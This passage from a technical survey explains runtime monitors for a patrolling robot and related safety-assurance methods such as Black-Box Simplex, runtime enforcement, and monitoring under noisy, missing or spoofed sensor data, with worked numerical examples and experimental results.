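4. Otherwise it returns "alert", lists the regions that failed, and gives the distance from each set's nearest face.

A point lies in a stored set if it satisfies every inequality of at least one of the set's polytopes, so the program only has to multiply, add and compare.

Suppose the monitor uses the five-second sets described earlier, and the robot is midway between the two regions with $z_1 = 1.5$ and $z_2 = 2.2$. The limit for both is 1.99 at that position. $z_1$ is 0.49 below the limit and $z_2$ is 0.21 above it, so the monitor raises an alert only for region 2.

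The distance to the nearest face is harder to interpret, because distances to some faces are in metres and distances to others are in units of uncertainty. If the robot is 0.1 metres from region 2's observation square and $z_2$ is still 2.2, the set is 0.1 metres away in one direction and 0.21 units away in another. The paper does not specify how to compare the two. A point can also be close to a face between neighbouring polytopes in the same union and still be deep inside the set. An operator might find a time more useful than a distance. In the gap, for example, an uncertainty of 1.5 takes just over two seconds to grow to 1.99.

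In the two-region example, the compositional check took 0.03 milliseconds per step on average, and the check against the full set took 1 millisecond. The two small sets contain 30 polytopes in total, and the full set contains 610. Both checks are fast enough for a robot with one-second time steps, so the small sets help mainly by saving 55 minutes of computation before deployment. For larger unions, Nenchev and Sotiriadis suggest merging polytopes, removing redundant inequalities, or using a search tree to find the few polytopes near the current point.

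### Looking one step ahead

Checking the next state before the robot moves, which requires the current command, is most useful with controlled sets.

In the 18-second patrol from the two-region example, the robot ends its visit to region 2 three steps from region 1's square, with $z_1$ at 2.57. At that position, the limit of region 1's controlled set, the stepped pyramid, is 2.63. If the robot leaves now, it reaches region 1 with an uncertainty of 3.91. If the command is to stay for another second, $z_1$ will rise to 2.96, which is outside the set.

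If the monitor has access to the command, it raises the alert immediately, while the robot can still leave in time. Otherwise, it raises the alert one second later. The robot then needs three more steps to arrive, and $z_1$ will be 4.49 when it does, so region 1 fails whatever the robot does. The earlier alert helps only if something can override the command within the same time step.

When the command is unavailable, Nenchev and Sotiriadis suggest allowing for every admissible command in the offline calculation. This can cause needless alerts. Suppose the robot is 0.1 metres inside the edge of region 1's square, $z_1$ is 2.6, and the monitor should warn one step before the state leaves the five-second set. One second of observation lowers $z_1$ to 2.08. That is acceptable if the robot stays in the square, where the limit is at least 2.86, but too high if it leaves, because the limit outside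 is 1.99. A monitor without the command has to raise an alert in both cases, whereas one with the command does so only if the robot is about to leave the square.

The gain also depends on the length of a time step. The laboratory robot's steps lasted 0.1 seconds, in which it could travel at most 2.6 centimetres. Looking further ahead would require knowing later commands, which are not available in advance from a black box.

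### The robot and its labyrinth

The four-wheeled robot weighed 5 kilograms and measured 44 by 40 centimetres. It steered by turning the wheels on its two sides at different speeds. Its sensors were wheel encoders, a gyroscope and a LiDAR laser scanner, which measured the distance to surrounding surfaces ten times per second across a 240-degree field of view. The high-level software ran on a Raspberry Pi, an inexpensive single-board computer.

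Nenchev and Sotiriadis divided the labyrinth's free floor by hand into ten adjoining convex cells, one for each region. The robot observed a region only while it was in that region's cell. Every region had an uncertainty limit of 10.

The patrol software followed a greedy policy. It selected the region with the highest uncertainty, sent the robot to the centre of that region's cell, and kept it there until the uncertainty fell below a target value before selecting the next region. A minimum time between visits and a small buffer around the target stopped it from switching back and forth too quickly. Nav2, a widely used open-source navigation package, handled the driving.

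Because the robot could observe only one cell at a time, it could observe each of ten regions with equal factors for at most a tenth of the time. If observation multiplied uncertainty by 0.80 per step, as in the two-region example, the growth factor could be at most $1.25^{1/9} \approx 1.025$, even if travel took no time. With a higher growth factor, every patrol would eventually let some region exceed its limit. The paper does not list the factors used in the laboratory, so readers cannot check whether any patrol could have kept all ten regions within their limits.

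### Uncertainty from laser detections

The robot first mapped the labyrinth. The experimenters then added small objects during operation, without blocking the robot's way, and the software counted new LiDAR detections in each cell. When the robot re-entered cell $i$, the software calculated the ratio $r_i$ of the new count to the previous one and used it to set the factor by which observation reduced the region's uncertainty:

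$$a_i = a_i^{\min} + \frac{\min\{r_i,\, r_i^{\max}\} - 1}{r_i^{\max} - 1}\,\bigl(a_i^{\max} - a_i^{\min}\bigr)$$

Here $r_i^{\max}$ is a chosen ratio beyond which further detections make no difference, and the software kept the result between $a_i^{\min}$ and $a_i^{\max}$. If those limits were 0.65 and 0.80 and $r_i^{\max}$ were 3, doubling the count would give a factor of 0.725. The robot therefore had to stay longer to reduce the uncertainty when it detected more new objects. The growth factor for unobserved regions remained constant.

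The monitor received real positions, but its uncertainty values came from the same multiplication rule as the model used to compute the sets. The test therefore could not reveal an error in that rule, such as a region whose map became outdated faster than the growth factor allowed. To detect such an error, the experimenters would have needed an independent measure of uncertainty, for instance the number of objects in each cell that were missing from the robot's map.

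### A patrol that neglected two regions

Nenchev and Sotiriadis computed the ten sets in advance, then monitored a run lasting several minutes in which the robot lingered in part of the labyrinth and neglected two regions. They compared their monitor with the threshold rule, which raises an alert only when the limit is reached.

The monitor raised its alerts before the limit and reported only the two regions that the robot had visibly neglected. A violation followed every alert within the grace period, so no alert counted as false. Checking all ten regions took an average of 0.3 milliseconds per step, a small fraction of the 100 milliseconds available. The researchers report similar results across three trials per configuration, each with different random starting conditions for the patrol and different object placements.

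The text does not quantify the lead time between the first alert and the violation, reporting only that the state left the set "well before" the uncertainty reached its limit. It also does not explain why the patrol failed. A greedy policy should eventually choose a neglected region, because that region's uncertainty keeps growing until it is the highest. The robot must therefore have stayed too long elsewhere, failed to reach the regions it selected, or run a modified policy. A monitor that detects one of these faults early may detect another late.

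The sets in this test may have been controlled sets, which is one possible explanation for the exit during loitering. If so, the speed margin would have shortened the warning. The model allowed 0.36 metres per second along each axis, but the robot could reach only 0.26. A journey of 4 metres along a straight corridor to a region would therefore take 11 seconds in the model, but at least 15 on the real robot. An alert at the edge of the set would have come about four seconds too late for the robot to reach the region in time.

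### Missing comparisons

The test shows that the monitor can run on a real robot's data and identify neglected regions before they reach their limits. The "no false alerts" result is much weaker evidence, because the paper reports only a failing patrol. In a run that ends in failure, even a monitor that always raises an alert can record no false alerts if the grace period is long enough, and the paper does not give its length. Testing healthy patrols would show how often the monitor raises an alert when nothing is wrong. The number of trials is also small, and three independent runs without a false alert are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a false alert in up to 63 per cent of runs.

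The threshold rule was an easy baseline to beat. A lower threshold would have been a fairer test, though uncertainty peaks at 3.91 in the healthy 18-second patrol, so a fixed threshold has to be at least that high to avoid false alarms. If the robot then stalls at region 2 instead of leaving for region 1, $z_1$ goes from 2.57 to 2.96, 3.40, 3.91 and 4.49. The threshold rule raises its alert at 4.49, after uncertainty has already passed the limit of 4. Region 1's controlled set also raises no alert during the healthy patrol, but it raises one at 2.96 during the stall, three seconds before the threshold rule does. The alert comes earlier because the set's limit depends on position, and a laboratory comparison could show how large this benefit is in practice.

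The labyrinth test also has no comparison with the full-system monitor because the full set was intractable. The authors had both sets for the two-region example but report only their sizes and speeds, not whether the two monitors' verdicts agree.

Nenchev and Sotiriadis had previously studied a robot with a single destination in *Monitoring Progress and Failure in Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2025), presented at the runtime verification conference RV 2025. According to their patrol paper, that work used stability certificates and short simulations of the near future. A stability certificate is typically a quantity that should keep falling as a system approaches its goal, so a monitor can detect a lack of progress when the quantity stops falling. They write that these monitors do not extend easily to patrols. One likely reason is that a patrol has no final goal. The robot has to leave each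 region after reaching it, so its distance from any given region rises and falls throughout a successful mission.

### From an emergency stop to a backup controller

The simplest automatic response to an alert is to stop. Nav2's Collision Monitor, part of the package that drove the labyrinth robot, can stop or slow a robot when sensors detect an imminent collision. It bypasses the route planner, so it can act even when the planner is wrong. But stopping is the wrong response to a neglected region, whose uncertainty keeps growing while the robot stands still. A patrol therefore needs a backup that can drive to the regions at risk.

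In the Simplex Architecture, an unverified advanced controller normally drives the system, and a decision module switches to a simpler baseline controller before the situation becomes unsafe. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, compare this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, where the student may drive as long as the instructor can still intervene.

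They use this architecture on a one-tenth-scale racing car. The decision module calculates all the states the car could reach over a short period under the advanced controller's current command. If any of them would involve a collision with an obstacle or another car, the safety controller takes over. The method works with any advanced controller because it considers only the effects of the commands. However, it assumes that other cars keep their speed and direction during that period, so an opponent that suddenly brakes can invalidate the forecast.

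The traditional version also requires engineers to prove beforehand that the baseline controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement for cyber-physical systems (CPS), which are machines controlled by software. It allows both controllers to be black boxes that can make mistakes.

### How Black-Box Simplex checks a plan

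The decision module always stores a backup plan, which is a sequence of commands. Each time step has five stages:

1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The baseline controller proposes a plan that begins with this command and then tries to bring the system to safety.
3. The decision module checks the new plan on a model of the system. If the plan is safe, it replaces the stored plan. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the stored plan remains.
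4. The decision module sends the first command of the stored plan to the machine and removes it from the plan. If only one command is left, it keeps that command and repeats it.
5. The machine moves to its next state.

For this to work, "safe" must mean that the system stays within the permitted states under any allowed disturbance, both while it follows the plan and if it then repeats the last command forever. For example, a plan for a car might end with the car parked at the roadside, where repeating the last command keeps it stationary.

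Safety is proved by induction. Suppose the system starts with a permanently safe plan. After one command, the rest of the plan is still permanently safe from the new state, and the decision module only replaces it with another permanently safe plan. The stored plan is therefore permanently safe at every step, so the system never leaves the permitted states. The proof holds whatever either controller proposes, provided the model is accurate and the decision module is correct.

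The states from which a permanently safe plan exists form a controlled invariant set, because the first command of the plan leads to another such state. Black-Box Simplex confirms that the current state is in this set by finding one such plan, which takes far less work than computing the whole set. But if it fails to find a plan, one may still exist.

A decision module could keep the system safe by rejecting every new plan, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove a second property, transparency. The advanced controller's command always takes effect if three conditions hold: each command leaves the system able to recover, the baseline controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan. Real controllers and checks will not fully meet these conditions, so the decision module will sometimes intervene unnecessarily.

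### Robots and aircraft crossing a circle

The first case study simulates robots that start on the edge of a circle and have to reach the opposite side. Both controllers plan ten steps ahead by numerical optimization. The study limited the number of optimization rounds to make the controllers produce unsafe plans. With seven robots, the baseline controller proposed a plan at step 11 in which two paths crossed. The decision module rejected it, and the stored plan brought the robots to safety. With 12 robots, the module rejected proposed plans ten times. All 12 reached their targets, and the smallest distance between any two was 1.724, just above the required 1.7.

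The decision module tested whether a plan was permanently safe by simulating it and then checking that the robots' straight paths from their final positions never crossed. This second check is not sufficient in general, because two robots travelling in opposite directions on parallel lines 1 unit apart never cross paths but still come closer than 1.7 units. The baseline controller makes such a case unlikely by steering robots outwards from the centre, but the proof requires a check that excludes it.

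When the authors added sensor errors or disturbances, the decision module had to check all the paths the robots might take. This took at most about 2 milliseconds on a laptop for seven robots with a total of 28 state variables.

The second case study simulates F-16 aircraft, each with 16 state variables. The advanced controller directs every aircraft straight across the circle, which would cause a collision at the centre. The baseline controller uses neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Most analysis of that system had covered only two aircraft. The first stored plan has every aircraft fly in clockwise circles forever. The required separation for Black-Box Simplex is 1,500 feet in the table.

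| Aircraft | Smallest separation with the neural networks alone | With Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the neural networks alone caused much larger detours. With 15 aircraft, Black-Box Simplex produced a roundabout-like manoeuvre that nobody had programmed.

The check for permanent safety is better here. At the end of the plan, the aircraft must be nearly level and the distance between every pair must have been growing for several seconds. If two objects move at constant velocity, the distance between them never shrinks once it starts to grow.

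The 15 aircraft have 240 state variables together, far too many for a precomputed set. Simulating one plan is still feasible, but the prototype may be too slow for live use. The prototype simulated a single aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. At that speed, simulating one minute of flight for all 15 aircraft, one after another, would take about 16 seconds, but the system chose a new manoeuvre every two seconds. A late check would not endanger the aircraft, because they would continue with the stored plan, but it would delay their arrival.

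### A backup plan for the patrol

Black-Box Simplex would need one change to work for the patrol. Its published plans end by repeating a single command forever, and a robot that does this neglects at least one region, so no such plan is permanently safe. Mehmood and colleagues mention that the definition could allow a longer sequence to repeat instead. A patrol plan could then end in the 18-second cycle. The decision module would simulate the cycle once and confirm that the robot returns to the same position with no region's uncertainty higher than before. Because the uncertainty update is monotone, each later cycle would be at least as safe as the first.

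This check would cover all regions with one sequence of commands, so it would avoid the conflict between separate controlled sets. For example, when the robot is midway between the regions and both uncertainties are 3.0, both per-part controlled sets accept the state, but no permanently safe plan exists. The decision module would therefore reject any command that led to this state. The computation would also remain manageable for ten regions, since each simulated step would update only the position and ten uncertainties.

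A decision module that raised an alert whenever it rejected a plan would be complete relative to the full controlled set if the model were right, but not sound, because a weak planner can miss a route that exists.

Some backup systems cannot fall back on an earlier plan. In a crowd, for example, a path that was free a second ago may now be blocked. *CoCoNav* (2026), a controller for robots among pedestrians, checks a small library of alternatives when its preferred motion fails a safety check. These include holding position, slowing down and braking along a straight or curved path. If none passes, the robot brakes anyway and the system logs that no certified action existed, which shows when the guarantee did not apply.

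### Editing the controller's commands

Runtime enforcement changes individual commands instead of switching to another controller. In *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026), an enforcer sits between a black-box controller and the machine. It can delay or suppress a command, or insert one of its own, including between the controller's scheduled actions.

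The case study is a cruise-control system that must keep a car more than 10 metres behind the one in front. The front car travels at a constant 50 kilometres per hour. The following car starts 95 metres behind it at 36 kilometres per hour, and its faulty controller accelerates too much. Without intervention, the car eventually breaks the 10-metre rule. The enforcer permits acceleration only when the gap is above 100 metres.

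| Time (s) | Controller's command | Enforcer's action |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | accelerate | delays it to 1.29, when the gap reaches 100 m |
| 2.00 and 3.00 | accelerate | passes both on |
| 5.22 | none | inserts "cruise" as the gap falls below 100 m |
| 6.00 | cruise | passes it on |
| 9.00 | accelerate | suppresses it, because the gap is 79 m |
| 10.67 | none | inserts "decelerate" |

The average response took 4.67 milliseconds per command, with one command due every second.

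An enforcer can only succeed if a suitable command is always available, which the 10-metre rule alone does not ensure. Sarwar and colleagues therefore derive the enforcer's limits from a curve of safe speeds,

$$v_{\text{safe}}^2 = v_f^2 + 2K(d - 10),$$

where $v_f$ is the speed of the car in front, $K$ is the strongest braking and $d$ is the gap. For a stationary obstacle, $v_f$ is zero and the formula has the same form as $v^2 \le 2ad$, the invariant set for the car approaching a wall.

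They also state a general condition for enforceability: from every permitted state, some action must lead to another permitted state. This resembles the definition of a controlled invariant set, but the printed version counts "stutter" (continuing as before) as an action. Stutter is always available and leaves the state unchanged at that instant, so every rule would satisfy the condition, even one the system is about to break. The condition is meaningful only if it also covers what happens as time passes after the action.

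For a patrol, inserting commands would matter more than suppressing them. A robot that neglects region 2 may never issue a command that is dangerous in itself. Blocking its movements would not send it to region 2, so the enforcer would have to insert a command to go there and keep it in force until the robot arrived.

### Missions that fail without a collision

In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) study a problem closer to the patrol. A self-driving car can avoid every collision and still fail its mission because it skips a required checkpoint, enters a restricted area or uses up its fuel budget. Their monitor simulates each high-level command several steps ahead. If the simulation predicts a safety violation or that the car could no longer complete its mission, a fallback controller takes over, slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

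They injected faults into the planner's commands in a highway simulator and ran each method 108 times.

| Method | Missions completed | Share of runs with the mission fault detected | Average fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Simplex for driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Mission check on the current state | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Mission check with look-ahead | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

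The third row corresponds to a threshold alarm. The monitor detected many faults and intervened often, but the car completed no more missions than it did without a monitor, because the detections came too late. The car completed more missions when the monitor looked further ahead, just over half with one or two steps of look-ahead and 72 to 73 per cent with four or more. The results were similar when a neural network supplied the commands. In 36 runs per method, the completion rate rose from 28 per cent without the monitor to 75 per cent with it.

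Tsai and Hariri also ran the system without injected faults as a control, which the labyrinth test lacks. Their monitor wrongly rejected 8 per cent of feasible commands with four steps of look-ahead, 11 per cent with six and 2 per cent with eight. The reported completion rates are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests only a handful of runs for each setting, so the irregular pattern may be due to chance. The fault-free runs still give an estimate of needless interventions, which runs with faults could not provide.

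The authors analyzed 30 failed missions and found that the fallback controller had taken over at some point in every one. They conclude that recovery was a bigger problem than detection, though nine failures also involved late or missing detection. A driving controller that only slows down and stays in its lane cannot make up for a missed checkpoint. Engineers who want a patrol alert to trigger a backup controller should therefore compute the set for that controller's actual speed and route planning, since a set that assumes the best possible response gives the backup too little time.

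## Noisy, missing and falsified measurements

The checks described so far treat the measured state as the true one, but a real robot estimates its position from inexact sensor readings. If the error has a known bound, each estimate corresponds to a set of possible states, and the monitor needs a rule for when only some of them lie in the invariant set.

### All possible states, or at least one

The doubling system has the controlled set $[-1, 1]$. If its sensor can be wrong by up to 0.1, a reading of 1.05 means the true state is between 0.95 and 1.15. The table compares three rules for reporting "healthy".

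| Rule | Readings accepted, by size | True states that may cause a false alarm | True states that it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All possible states are inside | up to 0.9 | 0.8 to 1 | none |
| The reading itself is inside | up to 1 | 0.9 to 1 | 1 to 1.1 |
| At least one possible state is inside | up to 1.1 | none | 1 to 1.2 |

In the patrol paper's terms, the first rule is complete and the third is sound. No rule that uses a single reading can be both, because a reading of 1.05 may come from a true state of 0.95, which the monitor should report as "healthy", or from 1.15, which should trigger an alert. A monitor could instead report "uncertain" for readings between 0.9 and 1.1.

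A missed exit from this set soon becomes detectable. Even under the best control, a state of 1.01 grows to 1.32 after five steps, which is large enough for the third rule to raise an alert too. The system exceeds its limit of 5 at the ninth step. The alert therefore leaves four steps to prepare for the failure, which became unavoidable when the state left the set.

### Margins and repeated readings

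A position error in the patrol can also make the monitor apply the wrong uncertainty limit. Suppose the error is up to 0.1 metres, the robot appears to be 0.65 metres from the centre of region 1, and $z_1$ is 2.5. The five-second all-input set allows $z_1$ up to 2.86 at that position. But the robot may be 0.75 metres away, outside the observation square, where the limit is 1.99 and $z_1$ could pass 4 within four seconds.

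If engineers shrink the square's half-side from 0.7 to 0.6 metres in the model, the monitor treats the robot as outside and raises an alert, which is unnecessary if the robot really is 0.65 metres away. For this set, shrinking the square gives the same verdicts as testing every possible position.

Nenchev and Sotiriadis list shrinking the observation sets and enlarging the invariant set as one remedy for noise, but the two measures have opposite effects. Shrinking the observation sets reduces misses and adds false alarms, while enlarging the invariant set does the reverse.

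Another remedy is hysteresis, which addresses chattering, where noise makes the verdict flip back and forth near the edge of the set. The monitor raises an alert only after $m$ violations in a row, or only when the state is beyond the edge by some margin. If noise pushes a healthy robot's reading over the edge one time in ten, independently at each step, the chance that three given readings in a row are all over the edge is one in a thousand.

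Waiting for three readings delays the alert. If the robot is in the gap between the squares when $z_1$ passes 1.99, the delay is two seconds. By then $z_1$ is 2.63, and only three of the five seconds of warning remain. With the laboratory robot's steps of 0.1 seconds, the delay would be only 0.2 seconds. Repeated readings also don't help against a constant error, such as a misaligned scanner, which shifts every reading the same way.

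### Readings that a proved model can explain

A method can also use the "all" and "at least one" rules at different stages. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, model both the controller's decisions and the physical motion. Before deployment, engineers prove that the modelled controller keeps *every* true state compatible with its measurements inside an invariant set. During operation, the monitor checks whether the model allows *at least one* possible true state before a step to lead to a possible true state after it.

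The monitor needs to find only one explanation that fits the model. The earlier proof shows that after any step that fits the model, every true state consistent with the final measurement is in the invariant set, so the real state is too. If no explanation exists, the real system has departed from the model and a fallback controller takes over. The fallback can replace a bad command before it reaches the motors, but the monitor can detect a physical deviation only after it has happened.

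In Mitsch and Platzer's running example, an aircraft avoids another whose constant speed it measures with an error of up to 0.1. Two readings within this error can differ by at most 0.2, so a monitor that compares each reading with the previous one raises an alert only when the difference is larger. A sensor that drifts slowly passes this test. Mitsch and Platzer show that, with an error bound of $\Delta$, the undetected deviation can grow to $2\Delta(n+1)$ over $n$ steps. In the example, this is 2.2 after ten steps, while the other aircraft's actual speed is only 0.5.

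Their second monitor remembers which speeds are compatible with all the readings so far. The following readings show the difference.

| Reading | Speeds compatible with this reading | Speeds compatible with all readings so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.55 |
| 0.58 | 0.48 to 0.68 | 0.48 to 0.55 |
| 0.62 | 0.52 to 0.72 | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.80 | none |

Consecutive readings never differ by more than 0.13, so the first monitor accepts them all. The second raises an alert at the fourth reading, because no constant speed is consistent with all four. It only has to store the lowest and highest speeds that fit the readings so far, however long the flight lasts.

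Mitsch and Platzer generated monitors for five models, including a train controller and a ground robot, and tested three of them in simulation. The monitors classified every step correctly when the sensors were perfect, even if the motors did not follow commands exactly, but misclassified some steps when the sensors had random errors. The guarantee assumes that no sensor's error ever exceeds its bound. It also requires a proved model of the controller, which for a black box could only be a behaviour contract.

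### Gaps in the record

Sensors fail, networks lose messages, and some systems measure infrequently to save energy. A monitor then has to determine what the system could have done between two samples. Linear interpolation can miss a violation, but a monitor that allows for any behaviour cannot rule out a violation in any gap.

In *Offline and Online Energy-Efficient Monitoring of Scattered Uncertain Logs*, Ghosh and André (2024, extending a 2022 conference paper) fill the gaps between samples with a bounding model, which includes everything the real system can do and possibly more. Their bounding models are linear equations whose coefficients may vary within stated ranges. From each sample, the monitor calculates which states the system could reach at every missing time step. If some are unsafe, it calculates where the system could go from them by the time of the next sample. If none of those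 states matches the next sample, the system cannot have been in the unsafe states.

The patrol model can serve as a bounding model. Suppose a log records $z_1$ as 3.2 and the next sample comes four seconds later. If the robot was away for the first two seconds, $z_1$ may have reached 4.23, above the limit of 4. Two seconds of observation at the fastest rate would then have lowered any value above 4 to no less than $4 \times 0.65^2 = 1.69$. If the next sample is 1.5, the monitor can rule out a violation. If it is 2.0, a violation is possible and the monitor has to report it.

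Ghosh and André tested the method on simulated logs from an anaesthesia system, an adaptive cruise control and an aircraft circling an object. Every log in the comparisons below was safe, so any report of a violation was a false alarm. With precise samples of the drug concentrations, the monitor confirmed that the patient was safe even when the log contained about 20 per cent of the time steps. With less precise samples, it raised a false alarm at 20 per cent of the time steps but not at 40 per cent.

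The aircraft sent its data over a network with delays, so the sample times were also uncertain, and the monitor tried every possible combination of them. When the log held about 7 per cent of the time steps, the monitor tolerated delays of up to 2 or 6 steps but raised a false alarm at 8. When the log held 10 per cent, the monitor tolerated a delay of 10 steps.

The online version uses the bounding model to find the first time step at which a violation is possible, and takes its next sample then.

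| System, 2,000 time steps | Samples in random log | Verdict from random log | Samples chosen online | Online verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia | 115 | false alarm | 84 | safe |
| Cruise control | 281 | safe | 50 | safe |

The online method used fewer samples because it took them when the system was close to the unsafe region. But it waits until a violation is already possible, which suits a monitor that only observes. To allow time for a response, engineers could define the violation as leaving an invariant set, so the monitor would sample earlier.

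The method is guaranteed to catch every violation that occurs at a discrete time step, but it can miss a brief violation between two steps. The guarantee also holds only if the bounding model includes the system's behaviour. The tests could not check this condition because Ghosh and André generated the logs from the bounding models.

### Constant offsets and fresh noise

An error bound alone doesn't show how errors in different readings are related. A badly calibrated sensor is wrong by the same amount every time, while electrical noise changes with each reading. If two positions in a log are both 0.1 metres too far to the right, the distance between them is still correct. A monitor that stores each position as an interval of ±0.1 metres doesn't record that the errors are equal, so it gives the distance an error bound of ±0.2 metres.

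*Cutting Corners on Uncertainty* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) gives each error its own symbol, so the monitor can track errors that several readings share. For instance, it writes a position as $4 + 0.1\Delta + 0.05\varepsilon_1$, where $\Delta$ is the constant offset, $\varepsilon_1$ is the noise in the first reading, and both lie between −1 and 1. When the monitor subtracts two positions, the offset cancels. But every new reading adds a symbol, so the monitor would eventually run out of memory.

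The possible states form a zonotope, a symmetric shape with a centre $c$ and one vector $g_j$ for each error symbol. When there are too many vectors, the monitor replaces the shape with a slightly larger one that has fewer vectors. Finkbeiner and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on a simulated factory robot that estimates its position from its acceleration and must stay out of part of the floor. Enclosing the shape in a box gave a false-alarm rate of 6.6 per cent, while the best method gave 2.5 per cent. In a separate test with up to 50 symbols, every method took less than 0.1 milliseconds per reading.

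A patrol monitor could test such an estimate against its stored polytopes. The whole zonotope satisfies an inequality $a \cdot x \le b$ exactly when

$$a \cdot c + \sum_j |a \cdot g_j| \le b.$$

An estimate that straddles two neighbouring polytopes fails this test for each, even if it lies within their union. The monitor would need another check to avoid a needless alert.

Finkbeiner and colleagues let engineers choose the share $p$ of the range of possible values that must lie beyond a limit before the monitor raises an alarm. For the doubling system with an error of 0.1, the upper alarm goes off when the reading exceeds $0.9 + 0.2p$. Setting $p$ to 0, 0.5 or 1 gives the three rules in the first table.

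They prove that replacing the shape with a larger one never suppresses an alarm if $p \le 0.5$ and never adds one if $p \ge 0.5$. At $p = 0.5$, the simplified monitor always agrees with the exact calculation, because the larger shape has the same centre and only the centre matters. They call this monitor sound and complete, but it treats its estimate as the robot's true state, so it can still miss violations or raise false alarms when the estimate is wrong.

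In September 2026, Krsmanović and colleagues improved their robot-arm monitor, which accepts false alarms in order to miss no violations. The new version predicts the next few readings and chooses the simplification method that should keep the shape enclosing the possible states smallest. At one memory limit, switching between methods cut the false-alarm rate to between 1.8 and 5.1 per cent, from 29.7 per cent with the best single method. Small neural networks learned to make the choice fast enough for a Raspberry Pi 5. A poor choice by the network can cause a false alarm but not a miss, because every method encloses all the possible states. The monitor missed no violations in about 700,000 events, but the arm and its sensor errors were simulated, and the guarantee holds only if the real errors stay within the assumed bounds.

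### Safety judged from images

A camera does not come with an error bound in metres. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to estimate safety margins, such as the clearance in front of a robot, from small images. They then use conformal prediction, the calibration method described earlier, to find how much to subtract from each estimate so that the result is a valid lower bound 90 per cent of the time. The monitor certifies a moment as safe if the lower bound is not negative.

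The rolling monitor estimates seven current margins and combines them over time to check requirements such as "the front has been clear for the last 16 steps". The semantic monitor directly estimates the smallest and largest value of each margin over several periods, 70 numbers in all. The table shows how much each monitor subtracts in a simulated crossing with three pedestrians. The front was always clear, so an ideal monitor would certify every moment.

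| Period to check | Rolling: amount subtracted | Rolling: moments certified | Semantic: amount subtracted | Semantic: moments certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.21 | 98.6% | 0.33 | 98.9% |
| 4 steps | 0.38 | 95.8% | 0.39 | 96.7% |
| 16 steps | 2.25 | 60.0% | 0.56 | 87.4% |

The rolling monitor has to allow for its worst error over the whole period, so it becomes very cautious when the period is long. The semantic monitor has a harder estimation task but only has to allow for error once, in the final result.

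Both designs also reached the promised 90 per cent on data from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic scenes. But when violations are rare, a monitor can be right more than 90 per cent of the time and still miss many of them. One requirement was met 96 per cent of the time, and the semantic monitor certified 85 per cent of all moments. Only 1.5 per cent of these certificates were wrong, but the wrong ones covered 32 per cent of the moments when the requirement was broken. The rolling monitor wrongly certified 10 per cent of those moments.

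Hoxha and colleagues also calibrated a stricter version, whose bounds must hold throughout the drive in 90 per cent of drives. It issued no false certificates in the tests, but the semantic monitor certified only 52 per cent of moments for the same requirement. For another requirement, which was met 62 per cent of the time, the monitor certified 4 per cent of moments.

The guarantees require calibration data with known true states and assume that new drives resemble those in the data. The Waymo tests used overhead views drawn from the vehicles' recorded positions rather than camera images, so they did not test how well the monitors would work in glare or rain, or with a dirty lens.

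### When the position is false

All these methods assume that measurement errors stay within known limits or occur at a known rate. A falsified signal can violate either assumption. Suppose the robot in the 18-second patrol stalls at region 2 when $z_1$ is 2.57, but someone has replaced its position signal with one that shows the normal patrol. The real uncertainty passes 4 within four seconds, but the monitor keeps reporting "healthy" because the false signal shows the robot arriving at region 1 on time.

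The laboratory robot would be especially vulnerable to false position data, because its software calculates each region's uncertainty partly from the robot's position, so a false position would corrupt both numbers that the monitor checks. Nenchev and Sotiriadis acknowledge that spoofed signals can mask violations and suggest several countermeasures, but they did not test any on the robot.

Redundant sensors can expose false readings. If two position sensors each have an error of at most 0.1 metres, their readings should differ by at most 0.2 metres along each axis, and a larger difference proves that at least one is wrong. With three sensors, of which at most one is false, the middle reading along each axis is within 0.1 metres of the true value. This works only if the sensors can't all fail for the same reason, such as a fault in a shared radio signal or map. To deal with uncertainty, Nenchev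 and Sotiriadis suggest overlapping fields of view, so that the robot can check a region from more than one place. They also recommend secure logging and attestation, which help to show that a signal comes unaltered from the right device but don't help if the sensor itself has been spoofed.

Another countermeasure is to compare the commanded motion with the reported motion. The difference between them is called the residual:

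$$r_k = (x_{k+1} - x_k) - u_k T_s$$

If the software commands the robot to stand still and the reported position moves 0.6 metres in a second, the residual is 0.6 metres. The limit has to allow for ordinary errors. If the robot's speed can differ from the command by 0.1 metres per second and each of the two positions can be wrong by 0.1 metres, the residual can reach 0.3 metres without an attack. If an attacker falsifies the position gradually, the residual may stay below this limit, as it did with the drifting speed sensor. Adding up residuals over a longer time makes the attack easier to detect, although ordinary speed errors add up too.

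The monitor can still check the speed limit without seeing the commands. If the robot moves at most 0.6 metres along an axis in one second, and each position reading is accurate to within 0.1 metres, then two readings taken a second apart can differ by at most 0.8 metres along that axis. If they differ by more, at least one of the readings is wrong.

### Control invariants and invariant sets

Security researchers call an expected relation between a machine's inputs and outputs a "control invariant". The residual test checks one such relation, between the command the robot receives and how much its position should then change. A controlled invariant set, despite the similar name, is a set of states, and checking whether the robot's state is in that set detects different problems.

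| Situation | Check of the controlled set | Check of the relation |
|---|---|---|
| The robot obeys its commands but neglects region 1 | alert | healthy |
| The software commands a stop, but false positions show a normal patrol | healthy | alert |
| The robot is stuck, but false positions match its commands | healthy | healthy |

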